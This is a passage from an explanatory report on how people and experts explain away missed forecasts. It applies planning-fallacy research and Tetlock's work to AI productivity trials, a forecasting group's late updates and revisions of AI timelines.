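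Some corrections don't involve the record. *Backward planning* reports experiments in which planning from the finish back to the present led people to predict later completion times. Paying for accuracy has been less useful. In MacDonald's Experiment 2, it led more students to average their past times, but their predictions were no more accurate. A bonus for finishing early is riskier because it gives people a reason to dismiss their record, although it may also make them work faster.

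Discounting past delays is sometimes right, so banning it would discard useful information. A team could instead write down how much time it expects each claimed improvement to save and check the figure afterwards. Nobody seems to have tested this on real projects. The students who were paid for speed achieved about two-thirds of the improvement they had predicted. A team with a similar record that expects to save three weeks would do better to plan on saving two.

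## Missed forecasts in AI projects and AI timelines

Like the thesis writers, a team predicting when its own AI model, product or data centre will be ready has a plan, a stake in finishing early and often a record of late work. Someone predicting when AI in general will reach some level of ability is closer to an observer, and the observers in Study 5 predicted later dates than the people doing the work. The 1994 findings therefore don't apply unchanged to AI timelines. The heads of AI companies make both kinds of forecast, because their own company is part of the field.

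### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial run in early 2025 by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. The trial looks like a case of people ignoring their own record. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and predicted how long each task would take with and without AI tools. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task, and the developers reported how long they spent.

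The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the study, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but they actually took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI.

But the developers had no record of a slowdown to explain away. Each had done about 15 tasks of varying difficulty, and nobody had done the same task both with and without AI. The slowdown appeared only when the researchers compared the two sets of tasks. The exit surveys that Becker and colleagues describe covered where AI had helped, how the developers had used it and how much faster they thought it had made them, but not why a forecast had failed.

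Faulty memory fits a little better, since the developers misjudged work they had just finished. But they had to estimate how long their tasks would have taken under the other condition, and even a perfect memory of every duration wouldn't have told them that. The trial shows that people can misjudge a tool's effect on their work even after weeks of using it. To test discounting, researchers would have to show developers their own results, ask them to explain the slowdown and then ask for a new forecast.

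A later survey comes a little closer to that. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI tools helped them. The median answers were that the tools made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question's wording. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR leans towards thinking that its staff gave more realistic answers because they knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, but it also suggests that they may have overreacted to that gap or do different work. If knowing about the trial did lower their estimates, they were learning mainly from a mistake other people had made.

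The trial's result may also have gone out of date quickly. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). For 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR (2026) considers this weak evidence and suspects that the true gains were larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

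### A late publication and the reasons for it

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, offers a small example of a late project. On 2 April 2026, the group wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) that it tentatively planned to update its forecasts every quarter. The next update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), came out on 16 August, nearly seven weeks after the second quarter ended. The group blamed "the crunch" to publish a new scenario and a post on regulation, and the time needed to change its forecasting model and document the changes.

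The group didn't rate these reasons, so the ratings here are this report's. The crunch is internal because the group chose its other projects, transitory because those pieces are now out, and fairly global because a crunch delays the group's other work too. The work on the model is also internal, but it is specific to these updates and more stable, since a group that keeps improving its model will have to keep documenting it. Only the crunch is a reason to keep the old schedule, and it is a doubtful one if the group plans more large publications. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published the next update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, on 10 November, almost six weeks after the third quarter ended.

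A tentative schedule for blog posts can't show how AI companies explain late models or data centres, where far more money is at stake. As of December 2026, no study seems to have rated AI developers' or forecasters' explanations on the three dimensions.

### How experts defend a failed prediction

People who forecast the whole field of AI may have a failed forecast to excuse rather than a late project of their own. To study how political experts handle failed forecasts, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked them for predictions with probabilities, then interviewed them again once the outcomes were known. In 1988, he asked specialists whether the Soviet Union would still exist in 1993. Overall, experts who were at least 80% certain were right only 45% of the time, according to the blog post *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence*. The experts who should have been most surprised by events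 stayed nearly as confident in their understanding of politics as the others.

A common defence was that the predicted outcome had almost happened. An expert who had expected the Soviet Union to survive could point to the coup against Gorbachev, which might have saved it. Others said that only their timing was off, that nobody could have foreseen some shock, or that politics is too unpredictable to forecast. All of these defences work equally well for AI forecasts that were too fast and too slow, as these invented examples illustrate:

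| Defence | After predicting too much progress | After predicting too little |
|---|---|---|
| Almost right | "One more good training run would have done it" | "Without one lucky idea, it would still be years away" |
| Only the timing was off | "It is still coming, just later" | "Progress will still stall, just later" |
| Unforeseeable shock | "Nobody expected the chip shortage" | "Nobody expected them to spend that much" |
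| Prediction is impossible | "Nobody can forecast technology" | "Nobody can forecast technology" |

The unforeseeable shock is the defence most like the visiting in-laws, because it is external, transitory and specific. "Almost right" is usually similar, since the forecaster blames the result on a narrow accident. With the timing defence, the forecaster gives no cause and only postpones judgement of the forecast. In "prediction is impossible", the cause is stable and global, so anyone who believes it should be less certain about every later forecast and should have been less certain about the original one.

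According to *Expert Political judgment*, a set of notes on Tetlock's 2005 book, he also compared how much experts changed their minds after a surprising result with how much they should have, given the odds they had stated earlier. "Foxes", who draw on many ideas, moved about 59% of the required amount. "Hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, moved 19%, and in some exercises they moved in the wrong direction. If the stated odds required an expert to cut their confidence in a theory from 80% to 50%, a typical fox would have cut it to about 62% and a typical hedgehog to about 74%.

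Many experts also remembered giving the actual outcome a higher probability than they had, so they had a smaller error to explain. People with opposing views could even feel that the same event had proved them right. In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock recalls that neither American liberals nor conservatives expected reforms as radical as Gorbachev's, yet almost everyone felt vindicated, and conservatives took the reforms as proof that Western pressure had worked.

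### Forecasts that were too slow

Recent AI forecasts have mostly missed in the opposite direction from the thesis writers' predictions, with progress coming sooner than forecast. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of these forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd (2026) found that the public and superforecasters (the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

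Todd's own forecasts were also too slow. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Other people missed by more. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, with a computer-checked proof. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

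Company leaders were the main exception, and were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to 18 months. This resembles the gap between planners and observers in Study 5. But company leaders know things that outsiders don't, and may want to impress investors, so the resemblance doesn't show that they were explaining away past delays. The pattern also isn't universal, since most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now.

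People who discount a missed forecast are likely to miss in the same direction again. A planner who dismisses a late project will probably be late again, because projects usually run late. A forecaster who predicted 32% and dismisses the actual result of 94% as a peculiarity of mathematics will probably keep predicting progress that is too slow. Discounting is therefore a sign that someone will not learn from a miss, but it doesn't show whether their next forecast will be too fast or too slow.

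Todd attributes the slow forecasts mainly to two mistakes. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, Todd misjudged how benchmark scores grow. Low scores tend to multiply, so a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. Both causes are internal, and the second applies to almost any benchmark, so neither is an excuse for ignoring the miss. Todd reports correcting both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecasting more accurately since. The Norwegian developers who reviewed their estimates also thought they were about to fix their mistakes, so later results are better evidence than the diagnosis that the mistakes have been fixed.

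### Revisions that took the miss seriously

The best-documented revisions come from the AI Futures Project. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, describes a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 with what had happened and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). They later raised this estimate to about 75%.

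They then asked what would happen if the rest of the scenario also ran at 65% of the pace. The jump to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029, or between mid-2028 and mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. This method is much like Kahneman and Tversky's advice to think about overruns as percentages, applied to a forecast for a whole field.

Lifland and Kokotajlo attributed one gap between forecast and actual progress to an error in a graph they had published, which showed how quickly AI would become able to do longer coding tasks. Progress was 66% as fast as the curve on the graph, but 104% as fast as a central version of the forecast from their April 2025 model. On the three dimensions, a graphing error is internal, transitory and specific. The error is a good reason to disregard that curve, and readers can judge the excuse for themselves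 because Lifland and Kokotajlo gave both figures.

By April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues had reversed course and shortened their forecasts because coding agents were improving faster than they had expected. Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for coding.

In November, Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts again after reading METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They calculated that METR's estimates imply AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. In August, the chance of this had been less than 4% even under their most aggressive model. They looked for what was wrong with the model instead of calling the result a fluke. They now expect that, unless companies deliberately slow down, there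 will be AI in 2027 that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

This was a large revision based on evidence that outsiders mostly can't check. Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR had found most informative, and METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Taking a miss seriously also doesn't guarantee a better forecast. In February the group concluded that its scenario had been too fast, and nine months later that its models had been too slow.

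The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a similar change. Earlier in 2026, he thought superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects it by 2030. One main reason is how quickly AI improved at mathematics. Patel treats this surprise as relevant to forecasts about AI research rather than dismissing it as a special case. He accepts that mathematics is unusual because a computer can check a proof but can't check most other work, but he argues that AI research also contains many well-defined problems with measurable results.

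Patel kept some earlier views. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel mentions having argued for a year and a half that models' limited ability to learn makes them less productive, and still rejects the idea that current systems could take over all office work. Keeping an argument while changing the date can be reasonable, but it can also be a version of the timing defence. Patel also gives a reason why the earlier obstacle matters less for AI research than for other jobs, so the revision is more than a timing defence.

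All these people chose to publish their mistakes. Forecasters who dismiss their mistakes have less reason to write about them, so these examples can't show how common either response is.

### When an old miss is poor evidence

AI methods and computing power change quickly, so an old miss may have little bearing on a new forecast. By the end of 2025, a developer who dismissed the 19% slowdown METR had measured as out of date was probably right. Tools kept improving after that. In METR's pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using the newer model Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot compared two AI models, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with either model than without AI.

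The slowdown depended on the tools of early 2025, so that finding is likely to go out of date faster than the gap of about 40 percentage points between what developers believed and what the researchers measured. The gap also depended on how people judge their own work, which better tools won't necessarily fix. In its 2026 survey, METR looked closely at seven people who said on at least two measures that AI had made their work ten or more times as valuable. It could see the finished work of only two, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

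A reason for a missed forecast is more credible if the forecaster gave it before the outcome. In November 2025, for example, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* to explain that 2027 had been their single most likely year, and that their median dates were somewhat later. They wrote this before 2027 arrived, but more than seven months after they published the scenario. The note is therefore weaker evidence of their original forecast than median dates recorded in April 2025 would be.

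A sound reason for dismissing a failed forecast should also apply to successful ones. If new training methods make a failed forecast from 2024 irrelevant, they also make a successful one from that year irrelevant. Tetlock's experts didn't apply this standard. *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence* notes that those who had been wrong often said they were almost right, but those who had been right very rarely said they were almost wrong.

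Forecasters can also ask whether they would accept the same reason from a rival. Someone who expects fast progress and blames a missed date on a chip shortage should be willing to accept a sceptic blaming a missed forecast on an unexpected breakthrough. Forecasters can check this by removing the names and dates from an explanation and asking people on both sides whether it justifies ignoring the miss. Nobody seems to have tested whether any of these checks improves AI forecasts.

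Finally, the number of times a forecaster has given reasons of this kind matters, as it did with the ten unlikely mishaps. A forecaster who has blamed each of the last five misses on a different unexpected breakthrough should allow for another such breakthrough in the next forecast.
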